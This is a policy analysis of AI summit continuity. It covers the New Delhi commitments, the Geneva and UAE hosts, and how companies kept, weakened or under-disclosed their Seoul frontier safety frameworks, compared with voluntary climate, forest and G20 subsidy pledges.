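India also asked AI companies for promises. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta joined the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The pact contains two commitments, and neither deals with severe risks from frontier AI.

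Under the first pledge, companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated results, which governments could use to see which jobs and skills AI is affecting. Under the second, companies will improve how they test their models in different languages and cultural settings, especially in developing countries. A model that performs well in English may give a farmer or a patient poor answers in another language, and developers who test mainly in English may never notice.

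All five global companies had also joined the Seoul commitments, which AGORA reproduces. In those commitments, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their chosen thresholds. The New Delhi commitments do not cancel the earlier promises, but they contain nothing as demanding. India and the Seoul hosts got very different pledges from the same companies, which shows how much the host's request matters.

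The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* reports that companies are to publish their findings under the usage pledge by the next AI summit. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary system that the G7 countries developed and the OECD runs. The New Delhi pledges could therefore be reviewed without relying entirely on the next host.

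Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called it "a good sign" that companies had made any commitments, and hoped these would lead to binding international agreements. The pledges are at least useful, because better data on jobs and better tests in neglected languages would help governments whatever happens to the Seoul commitments.

### What Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates plan

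The theme of the Geneva summit in June 2027 is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government set two priorities for the summit in August 2026: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for everyone, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Safety is thus again among the host's stated aims, but as part of a broad agenda.

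Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of carrying out the plan. The main event should cost about six million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government has ruled out letting them influence the agenda or the political results.

The emphasis on "use" leaves some doubt about whether the summit will address the most severe risks, many of which arise while companies are developing a model or deciding whether to release it. The Swiss news agency's account in La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), though, mentions trustworthy and responsible development as well as use. At a UN meeting in July, Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is preparing the summit, said he wanted to include developing countries and connect rules more closely with science and practical applications, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial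 de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats.

Some Swiss politicians want more from the Geneva summit. Gerhard Andrey, a member of the lower house of parliament, wrote in November that it must end with more than a nice group photograph. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026), he considers this a critical moment in human history because AI systems are becoming more powerful within weeks and months.

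The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit and co-chair the Geneva meeting, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). Its announced aims include responsible use of AI, faster adoption and help for developing countries. Co-chairing should at least let its officials learn from the Swiss before they host.

Earlier summits suggest that an overlap between hosts can help a subject stay on the agenda. Severe risks remained prominent in Seoul while Britain was co-host, and the broader agenda of the Paris summit, which India co-chaired, continued in New Delhi. These are only two cases, and in both the next host may have wanted the same agenda anyway. They also show that an overlap can carry forward a new agenda just as well as an old one.

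### The case for letting hosts choose

A summit on frontier AI might never have happened if hosts had not been free to choose the subject and the guests. In 2023 Britain chose an unusual subject, invited a small group and obtained a joint warning from the United States and China within months. If about 100 governments had needed to agree on the agenda first, many would have asked to put development, jobs or access to technology ahead of catastrophic risk. Dennis and colleagues think the summit series may have saved years compared with building an institution in the usual way.

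A host that can shape the meeting around its own interests is also more willing to put political effort into it. India attracted more than 20 heads of state and the heads of the leading AI companies. The Indian prime minister probably would not have put the same energy into a technical review of British and Korean pledges.

The wider agenda brought in countries that Bletchley had left out. Three African governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, seven signed in Paris and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text. Any future agreement on severe risks will work better if these governments already take part, especially as powerful models spread to more countries. They are unlikely to keep coming if richer governments set the agenda in advance.

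The United States also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a year after refusing to endorse the Paris statement, even though its delegation leader, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejects global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. India's draft suited that preference. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and governments only "take note of" or "recognize" most of its initiatives.

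The American endorsement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Relations between the United States and India were improving, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, during the summit. The United States therefore had reasons to please its host that had little to do with the agenda, and the declaration required almost nothing of it. Still, China and every G7 country endorsed the same text, and a later host can do more with a meeting they are all willing to attend than with one that some of them avoid.

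### Dropping a predecessor's unfinished work

Each host can set the summit's agenda, which let Britain add severe risks and later let France and India drop them. The clearest example is the work on risk thresholds that ministers agreed to in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions the thresholds.

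The later hosts, France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, had all been part of this plan, having joined the ministerial statement in Seoul. When France became host, no rule required it to put its own promise on the programme or to explain leaving it out.

The thresholds disappeared from the AI summits without anyone having to defend dropping them. Under the climate process's carry-over rule, they would have gone onto the next agenda. They might have stalled there, as the guidance on the features of climate pledges has, but a government that wanted to abandon them would have had to ask others to delete the item.

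Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that severe risks need a separate process, and that forcing them back into the New Delhi summit would only produce a weak compromise. His advice would spare future hosts an argument, but it would also give up the annual or near-annual occasion when heads of government and AI executives might have to answer for the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul.

Most of the benefits of host freedom come from the ability to add subjects. India could have discussed farming, languages and jobs and still set aside an hour to review the thresholds or the companies' frameworks. The declaration is a harder conflict, because India might have lost the American endorsement if the text had repeated Bletchley's warning. A host can hold a review session without such an endorsement, even when its guests cannot agree on what to write about it.

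The pledges made at India's summit now depend on the next host, Switzerland. The companies are to publish their usage data by the Geneva summit, but the Swiss government's August announcement doesn't mention the New Delhi or Seoul commitments. The organisers have until June to include them in the summit.

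## Which results of the AI summits outlasted the change of host?

The early summits produced three results that governments expected to continue: the safety pledges companies made in Seoul, a scientific report on AI risks, and a network of government institutes that test AI models. The report and the network have continued under every later host, but the pledges have done less well. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies that had joined the pledges had published a safety framework. The number was still 12 in September 2026, and several of those companies had loosened their frameworks in the meantime.

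The report and the network have staff whose work does not depend on the host, while nobody has the job of looking after the pledges. That may explain why the pledges have lasted less well, but a promise to hold back a profitable model is also much harder to keep than a promise to write a report.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Nine of the 16 companies that first agreed to the Seoul commitments were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined three days before the Paris summit: Nvidia and Magic AI from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China.

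The text that AGORA reproduces groups eight promises under three outcomes, and five of the promises concern managing risk. Each company will assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It will set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and set out what it will do if a model reaches one. It will also keep improving its methods. As a last resort, it will not develop or deploy the model at all, a promise the UK government featured prominently in its announcement.

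The other three promises deal with accountability and openness. Each company will assign named roles and enough resources to the work, report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain how outsiders help check this. If it can't publish something, it should still share it with "trusted actors" such as its home government.

Only the duty to publish a safety framework had a deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025.

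### Who published a framework?

The Midas Project (2025), an AI industry watchdog, checked whether each of the original 16 companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the Seoul commitments by 10 February 2025. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker found that six had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

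The tracker also graded the companies, and even those that had fulfilled every part got mediocre marks. Anthropic's B- was the best grade, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records whether each of the 20 companies has published a framework for severe risks, but not whether the framework contains everything promised. In March 2025 it listed twelve companies that had published one. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six (01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) had published no framework.

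These counts are consistent. Without Magic AI and Nvidia, which joined late, METR's list has ten companies with a framework and six without. The tracker has ten companies that complied fully or partly and six that fell short. They differ mainly in how they treat incomplete work. METR included xAI, which had published only a draft, whereas The Midas Project named it among the companies that had not met every part of the promise.

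Later counts have not changed the total. METR still listed the same twelve companies in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reported that eight of the 20 had failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies. That matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most recent count, collected every public version of the frameworks and again found twelve developers.

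| Count | Date | Companies covered | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | The original 16 | Has the company publicly fulfilled every part of the promise? | 6 fully, 4 partly, 6 not |
| METR | March 2025 | All 20 | Has it published a framework for severe risks? | 12 yes, 8 no |
| METR | December 2025 | All 20 | The same | 12 yes, 8 no |
| Zhu | September 2026 | Developers that published after the Seoul summit | Is there a public framework to collect? | 12 |

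The timing suggests that the deadline prompted companies to publish. More than half of the twelve companies announced their frameworks in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and METR already had all twelve on its list that March. At least seven therefore published within about three months, around the date of the Paris summit. In the following year and a half, with no new deadline, no company joined them. MiniMax and 01.ai made the commitment three days before it was due and still have no framework on any of these lists.

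The Seoul summit led at most nine of the twelve companies to write their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes those frameworks as an inspiration for the commitments.

Every company on the list signed a promise to publish, and the text does not exempt those whose models fall behind. Some of the eight might still answer that they had nothing to report, because the commitments apply only to frontier models. The text defines these as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and a company that has fallen behind could argue that it no longer makes any.

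### What the frameworks contain

A published framework may still leave out much of what the company promised. METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine defined dangerous levels of capability, nine set conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Only six had all three, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This test is slightly stricter than the Seoul text, which lets companies base their thresholds on something other than capabilities.

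Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, some adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues thought might be natural in such a young field. But they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. That is a problem because the Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

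### After the Paris deadline

After February 2025 the companies had no further deadline and no official reviewer. As of June 2026, the UK government's list of signatories showed no update since the one just before the Paris summit.

The duty to explain changes publicly continued. Zhu's study offers a way to test how well companies have met it, although Zhu designed the study to measure general disclosure, not compliance with the Seoul text.

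Zhu looked at twelve revisions by seven companies, traced each commitment from the old version to the new one, and recorded whether it had become stronger or weaker in substance. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

The study then compared the changes with what each company had published about its revision. Companies had published some account, such as a list of changes or a blog post, for eight of the revisions. A reader who relied on these accounts would have missed 64% of the substantive changes or would not have known whether they weakened or strengthened a commitment. The figure falls to 30% under a looser test that accepts a mention of the general kind of commitment affected. Companies were less likely to disclose a weakening than a strengthening. Under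 the stricter test, 70% of weakenings failed, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which contained 88 substantive changes. On the face of it, this breaks the promise to explain changes publicly.

These percentages are uncertain, partly because language models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction and no other person checked it independently. The coders often disagreed over whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. They agreed much more on whether a commitment had become weaker, so the 75% figure is more reliable. Zhu also warns that a change missing from a company's list of changes is not evidence that the company meant to hide it.

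The following examples are from Zhu's comparison.

| Revision | Earlier version | Later version | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Will continue to enable external research and government access for testing | Third-party evaluation at the company's discretion | Not in its list of twelve changes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold at which AI speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold without a number or dates | Said that it had "sharpened" its definitions |
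| Anthropic, February 2026 | Will pause training if it lacks the required security for a model | Will delay if it is ahead of competitors, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Explained the change at length |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Will discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Said it was "adjusting" the schedule |
| Meta, 2026 | Will not release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | Will release it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | Stated the change |
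| xAI, June 2026 | Will keep a model's dishonesty rate below one in two on a named test | General criteria without that number | Nothing |

Some revisions also strengthened or expanded frameworks. Ten of the 16 changes to existing commitments in Google DeepMind's next version were improvements, and Meta added 57 commitments when it relaxed its rule on releases. Companies still revise the documents often. Anthropic reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Meta published version 2.1 in October under a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026).

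A change can also be easy to miss when the version number stays the same. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 with a slightly different text. The original had applied to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of existing ones, as the Seoul definition does. Meta deleted "match or", so the text no longer covered models that only matched existing ones.

Anthropic's revised framework makes delaying a dangerous model depend on the company's lead over competitors. This may conflict with its Seoul promise to hold such a model back, but nobody has the authority to decide whether it does. Anthropic could say that the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they give reasons, and that it gave them. A critic could reply that the text lets a company change how it meets a commitment but not drop one.

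### A report with its own staff

Yoshua Bengio leads the scientific report that governments launched at Bletchley. Independent experts write it, and staff at the British government's AI institute run its secretariat. Bengio's team released an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit.

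The French organisers left discussion of the report to a back room at the Paris summit. But they did not control its writing or funding, so the team could carry on with the next edition whatever happened at the summit.

The report has continued to cover the companies' frameworks since the summits stopped discussing them. The November 2025 update counted them, and the 2026 edition assessed them as a group. It called their effectiveness uncertain and found few outside checks on whether companies comply, because the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and there are no standard external audits. The report does not judge each company by name and ask it to respond, which a review of the pledges would need to do.

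### The institute network and its new name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States soon announced its own. In the Seoul Declaration, governments supported an international network of such bodies. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

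Each government pays for its own institute, so the network does not rely on a summit host for staff or money. It has survived partly because the network and its members changed their names and stated focus. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. That June, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

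The new name leaves out the word "safety", but the members still work on how to test advanced models. They met in Seoul in July 2026, discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents, and completed their first joint guide to good practice. The United States is still a member, though its government has changed its AI policy in many other respects.

More countries also want an AI security institute. Germany decided to create one in June 2026, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in cyberattacks (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). The government has not yet decided what the institute will do when its researchers find a serious risk.

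The institutes have technical staff who could check parts of the Seoul commitments, but they depend on the companies they would be checking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. If an institute published a list of broken promises, companies might be less willing to give it access.

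### Did the pledges fade because nobody looked after them?

If the lack of an owner is the main explanation, companies should have acted before the deadline and lost interest afterwards, while work that had its own staff should have continued. The evidence fits both predictions. The rush of frameworks in early 2025 and the long gap since are especially telling because publishing a framework is cheap for a company of this size, so the cost can hardly have deterred the eight that did not publish.

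An earlier set of pledges shows a similar weakness. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting, but nobody set up a way to monitor them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The method may underrate some companies, because a company that kept a promise without publishing the evidence scored zero for that promise.

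A permanent body responsible for the frameworks would not necessarily have made them stronger. The climate secretariat keeps a complete list of late pledges but can't make governments submit them on time. Anthropic publicly changed its position on pausing and explained why, so a better record would have added little in that case.

### Did the change of government in Washington matter?

President Trump took office in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. If that was the main cause of poor compliance, American companies should have become the least likely to publish a framework, and compliance should have been good before January 2025 and worse afterwards.

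Nine of the eleven American companies have published a safety framework, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia published their first frameworks after Trump's inauguration. The companies without one include Mistral AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, whose home governments have hosted or will host an AI summit.

Promises were also weakening before the new administration took office. The low scores on the White House pledges rest on evidence that runs only to the end of 2024, when the president who had asked for the pledges was still in office. In October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit, Anthropic made the first major revision of its commitments. It had made a general commitment to pause when its safety measures fell behind, and it now committed instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu classed 47 of the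 revision's 57 substantive changes to existing commitments as weakenings.

Other governments' choices may explain some of the differences between companies. Chinese developers, for example, have commitments at home that may matter more to them. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found no published framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) and criticised the company for leaving the matter to government guidance.

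American policy helps explain the institutes' new names and the cautious wording of the New Delhi Declaration. It may also have discouraged other governments from asking companies about the Seoul commitments. But American policy has at times moved toward regulation. The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security, and several states have passed laws that mirror the industry's own practices, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

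### Did competition make the promises too expensive?

If competition is the main explanation, companies should keep the promises that are easy to keep and weaken those that could lose them customers, mentioning their rivals when they do. The promises about pausing fit this pattern. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors.

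OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Anthropic justified its 2026 revision by citing collective action problems, in which each company would be safer if all held back, but one that holds back alone loses out.

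The companies' later statements are consistent with their explanation that rivals drove the decision, though companies have every reason to blame rivals for a decision they wanted to make anyway. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other leading companies stopping too, and none offered to go first.

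A promise to pause also becomes harder to keep as models improve, even if competition stays the same. In 2024 a company could promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability and expect the promise to have no effect for some time. Once its best model is close to that level, the same promise could prevent its next release. Anthropic said it wanted to revise its policy "before we reach these higher levels".

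Companies do sometimes accept a burden to follow their frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds. The framework changed what Anthropic did, but the protections were manageable, the company could still release the model, and no rival was delayed.

Competition explains the smaller changes less well. Microsoft would not have lost many customers by discussing its framework twice a year instead of once, and Google DeepMind did not need to remove a number from a threshold to keep up with OpenAI. Competition also does not explain why Samsung and IBM have not published a framework for severe risks.

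The invented example of the AI company with €10 million safety tests and €40 million of reputation at stake shows how the explanations can work together. If competition doubles the cost of keeping the promise to €20 million, the company keeps it only if the chance of a check is at least 50%, up from 25%. A permanent reviewer can help at that level by making a check more likely, but if the cost rises above €40 million, the company breaks the promise even when a check is certain.

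### Why the report is an imperfect comparison

The scientific report and the institute network may have survived because they had staff, or because they threatened nobody's business, so their survival does not prove that an office would have saved the pledges. AI companies don't have to give up revenue for Bengio's team to publish another edition of the report. The institutes require more, since companies have to share unreleased models with them, but companies also benefit when government experts find a flaw before criminals do.

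The promise to publish a framework is a better test because it also required little of companies. It had a deadline, but no one was responsible for following up, and progress stopped soon after the deadline passed. Reminders and a second deadline would probably have led a few more companies to publish, much as the climate secretariat eventually gets most national plans by keeping a calendar. They might also have made companies more careful to list what they had changed.

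Competition and the approach of the thresholds are the more convincing explanations for what happened to the promise not to build or release a dangerous model. A reviewer could have asked each company in Paris and New Delhi whether it still stood by that promise, which would at least have made a retreat more embarrassing. Britain already had technical staff, a list of signatories and a role in both the report and the network. It could have given someone this task without creating a new organisation, but neither it nor any later host has done so.

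## Have voluntary pledges lasted elsewhere without a permanent office?

Some have, at least for a few years. At four nuclear summits between 2010 and 2016, governments made voluntary pledges to secure or give up material that terrorists could use in a bomb. The summits had no secretariat, but governments kept most of their early pledges. The G20's 2009 promise to phase out fossil fuel subsidies has lasted longer, because leaders keep repeating it, but it has achieved much less.

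The pledges in the table all come from outside the NDC system and the AI summits. Some have their own office, some use another organization's, and some have none.

| Pledge | Who pledged | Who keeps the record | Next date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane, 2021 | 159 governments and the European Commission | UN bodies and outside researchers | None fixed before the 2030 target | Emissions have risen since 2020 |
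| Forests, 2021 | 143 governments and the EU | Research and campaign groups | None fixed before the 2030 target | Deforestation in 2025 was 17% below the 2018–2020 average, but needed to be 50% below |
| Fossil fuel roadmap, 2026 | Nobody; Brazil wrote it as a guide | No one has the job | Brazil suggests using the 2028 stocktake | Five national roadmaps by November 2026 |
| Fossil fuel subsidies, 2009 | G20 members | International agencies and outside groups | A yearly summit, but no deadline for the promise | Six countries reviewed in the first ten years |
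| Hiroshima code for AI developers, 2023 | Companies that choose to report | The OECD | A yearly invitation to update | 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026 |
| Nuclear security, 2010–2016 | About 50 governments | Governments themselves and outside researchers | The next summit, until 2016 | About 80% of the first national pledges kept within two years |
| Open government, since 2011 | About 75 national governments | A permanent support unit and an independent reviewer | A new action plan, usually every two years | Roughly two-thirds of commitments largely carried out |

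### Promises on the sidelines of the climate conference

A COP is a convenient place to launch a pledge because leaders and journalists are already there, and a pledge made outside the negotiations doesn't need consensus. At COP 26 in Glasgow in 2021, about 100 governments joined the Global Methane Pledge, which the United States and the EU had prepared. More than 140 signed a forest declaration, which the British hosts promoted. Neither has the reporting duties or the five-year schedule that apply to NDCs.

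Members of the methane pledge aim to cut the world's methane emissions by at least 30% between 2020 and 2030. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that comes from cattle, landfill sites, coal mines, and oil and gas wells. *Global Methane Pledge* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026), a review for the climate research organisation NewClimate Institute, found that membership had grown to 159 governments and the European Commission, and that these countries produce 61% of global methane emissions. The review also compared ten large emitters in the pledge with ten outside it. Emissions rose between 2020 and 2024 in nine of the members and seven of the non-members, and the review found no evidence that members do better.

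The Global Methane Pledge's 30% target is global, and no country has its own share of it. Hoppe and Scheewel think this probably encouraged governments to join. It also means that if the world misses the target in 2030, nobody can say which governments broke their word. When Australia joined in 2022, its government stressed that the commitment was "aspirational" and "non-binding" and ruled out new laws or taxes on livestock emissions. It expects the country's methane emissions to fall by 1.5% over the decade. The pledge seems to have helped in Nigeria. The government already had a target for its oil and gas industry before joining, and it introduced methane regulations afterwards, but the country's emissions from livestock and waste are still rising.

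Progress on the methane pledge is well documented. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Methane Status Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN Environment Programme and a partner body, compares emissions with the target. According to Inside Climate News' *International Effort to Curb Emissions of a Climate Super Pollutant Falls Short*, the report projected that emissions would rise by 5% by 2030, or fall by only 8% if governments keep their current promises. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition also notes that projected emissions for 2030 are lower than earlier forecasts because of national policies, regulations and market changes. The pledge may have contributed to some of those policies, but a worldwide total can't show how much.

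The forest declaration has a similar problem, and governments don't agree on what they promised. Some take the pledge to "halt and reverse forest loss" by 2030 to mean an end to clearing natural forest, while others would accept clearing if people plant enough trees elsewhere. Hoppe and Scheewel (2026) report in *Glasgow Declaration on Forests and Land-use* that, days after Indonesia signed, one of its officials called the commitment "unfair", and the country said it would aim for no net loss.

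Global deforestation hardly changed for three years after the Glasgow climate summit. It then fell by 15% in 2025, to seven million hectares, according to allAfrica's *La déforestation recule, mais son éradication d'ici 2030 est hors de portée* (2026). *Global deforestation falls 15 per cent, but world remains off track* (Nitnaware, 2026) calls this the sharpest yearly decline since the 2018–2020 baseline. Both reports draw on the yearly Forest Declaration Assessment, produced by a coalition of research and campaign groups.

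For deforestation to fall in a straight line to zero in 2030, it should have been half its 2018–2020 average in 2025. The World Resources Institute's *Deforestation and Restoration Targets Tracker* shows that deforestation in 2025 was 83% of that average, but losses of untouched tropical rainforest were 11% above the baseline.

The forest declaration has something like an office. A group of signatories set up the Forest and Climate Leaders' Partnership in 2022 to carry it out, and Hoppe and Scheewel rate its institutions highly, with transparent governance and a public budget. But the partnership has only 39 members, compared with the 143 governments that signed the declaration, and it can do little about those that stay out. Indonesia has not joined. National politics seems to explain changes in deforestation better than the partnership does. Colombia, for example, has reduced deforestation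 considerably since President Petro took office in 2022.

Governments have also repeatedly renewed their forest promises without a secretariat to schedule them. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) traces the 2030 goal to the New York Declaration on Forests, which 39 countries joined in 2014. Governments made a similar promise in Glasgow in 2021 and wrote the goal into the first global stocktake in 2023. At COP 30 in 2025, 93 countries backed a Brazilian plan for a deforestation "roadmap". Each new host had a reason to launch something on forests, but none had to first ask the earlier signatories what they had done.

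### Brazil's fossil fuel roadmap

Governments had already called in Dubai for a transition away from fossil fuels, so Brazil's COP 30 presidency wrote a roadmap for that transition instead of seeking a new pledge. It collected 267 contributions, 21 of them from countries or groups that together represent 115 parties, and published the roadmap on 3 November 2026, according to the COP30 Presidency's *Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels Roadmap*. The document includes indicators that a country can use to judge how much it depends on fossil fuels and how well it could manage without them.

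A week later, Brazil presented the roadmap to the UN Secretary-General and the climate secretariat in Antalya, according to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026). The COP 30 president told delegates that the roadmap was "not a mandate" and had nothing to do with the negotiations, according to Dunne's *Fossil-fuel roadmap presented at COP31* (2026). A dispute over it still contributed to the failure of the Antalya Pact.

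The roadmap proposes joint work until 2033. The COP30 Presidency looks to future COP presidencies and the global stocktake for follow-up. Brazil's presidency has now ended, and a future one can ignore the roadmap. The stocktake is safer because governments must hold it in 2028 anyway and the first one included the Dubai call on fossil fuels.

Supporters have also started a separate series of conferences, the first of which took place in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026. Ireland will co-host the next one in the Pacific in 2027, according to Mongabay's *Santa Marta report by 57 nations defines rapid fossil fuel transition path* (2026). By November, five countries, all European, had published national roadmaps. *Assessing National Roadmaps for Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026), a scorecard by campaigners, rates all five below good practice. After half a year, it is too early to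 say much about whether the series will last.

### How the G20 and G7 keep going

The G20, a group of large economies, has no secretariat, and a different member chairs it each year. Much of its continuity comes from officials called sherpas. Each leader appoints one to negotiate the summit texts through the year, and many sherpas stay in the job for several summits. They remember what their governments agreed to last time and can object if a new host drops it.

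The G20 also has a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts coordinate. Velasco and colleagues say it is meant to ensure smooth transitions and institutional memory. The outgoing host can explain what is unfinished, and the incoming one has a year to prepare. But a troika works only if its three members cooperate. In November 2025, President Trump said that the United States, the incoming host, would not invite South Africa, the outgoing host, to its G20 summit.

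The G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, also relies on sherpas. Its members preside in a fixed order, so each knows its turn years in advance. Since 2010 the group has published regular reports on whether its members are keeping their promises on development aid. The members' own officials write these reports.

### The G20's promise on fossil fuel subsidies

G20 leaders promised in Pittsburgh in September 2009 to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term". They defined neither expression. Britain, for instance, maintained for years that it had no such subsidies, although critics pointed to its tax breaks for North Sea oil and gas. When the leaders met in New Delhi in 2023, they repeated the promise with the same "medium term" timeline.

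Finance ministers later agreed on voluntary peer reviews. Two countries volunteer as a pair, and each writes a report on its own subsidies. A team from other governments and international organisations then comments on each report. China and the United States published the first pair in 2016, Germany and Mexico followed in 2017, and Indonesia and Italy in 2019. Argentina and Canada agreed in 2018 to go next but had not published their reviews five years later.

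Countries were more candid in the reviews than in their leaders' statements. The United States listed subsidies worth about $8 billion a year, most of them tax breaks that only Congress could repeal. Congress left most of them in place, and the G20 had no set date for asking the American government about them again.

The independent evidence is mixed. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects promises from each summit and gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. Across all subjects, the average score is equivalent to about 70% compliance. But the group looks mainly at what a government has done since the previous summit, so a member can score well for a new measure while its subsidies remain large.

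In 2018 the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, and its partners applied a stricter test to the G7 countries, all of which belong to the G20. They scored each country on how far it had gone in ending its support for fossil fuels. France came first with 63 points out of 100, and the United States came last with 42. In 2020 IISD and two partner organisations extended the exercise to the whole G20 and estimated its members' support at $584 billion a year in 2017–2019, 9% less than in the previous three years.

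A fall of that size doesn't show much by itself, because energy prices drive much of the change in subsidies. A government that holds petrol at a fixed price spends more when oil becomes expensive. The International Energy Agency estimated worldwide subsidies to consumers at $312 billion for 2009, over $1 trillion for 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up prices, and about $620 billion for 2023.

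Some G20 members did make real reforms. India stopped subsidising diesel in October 2014, and Indonesia ended most petrol subsidies a few months later. The oil price was falling, so drivers hardly noticed, and both governments wanted the money for other things. The G20 promise may have given their finance ministers an extra argument, but the timing suggests the oil price mattered more.

The G20 promise had a yearly meeting, experienced officials and a troika, but no one could tell when a country was late in meeting it. This kind of continuity can keep a pledge in the summit text for years without getting countries to act on it.

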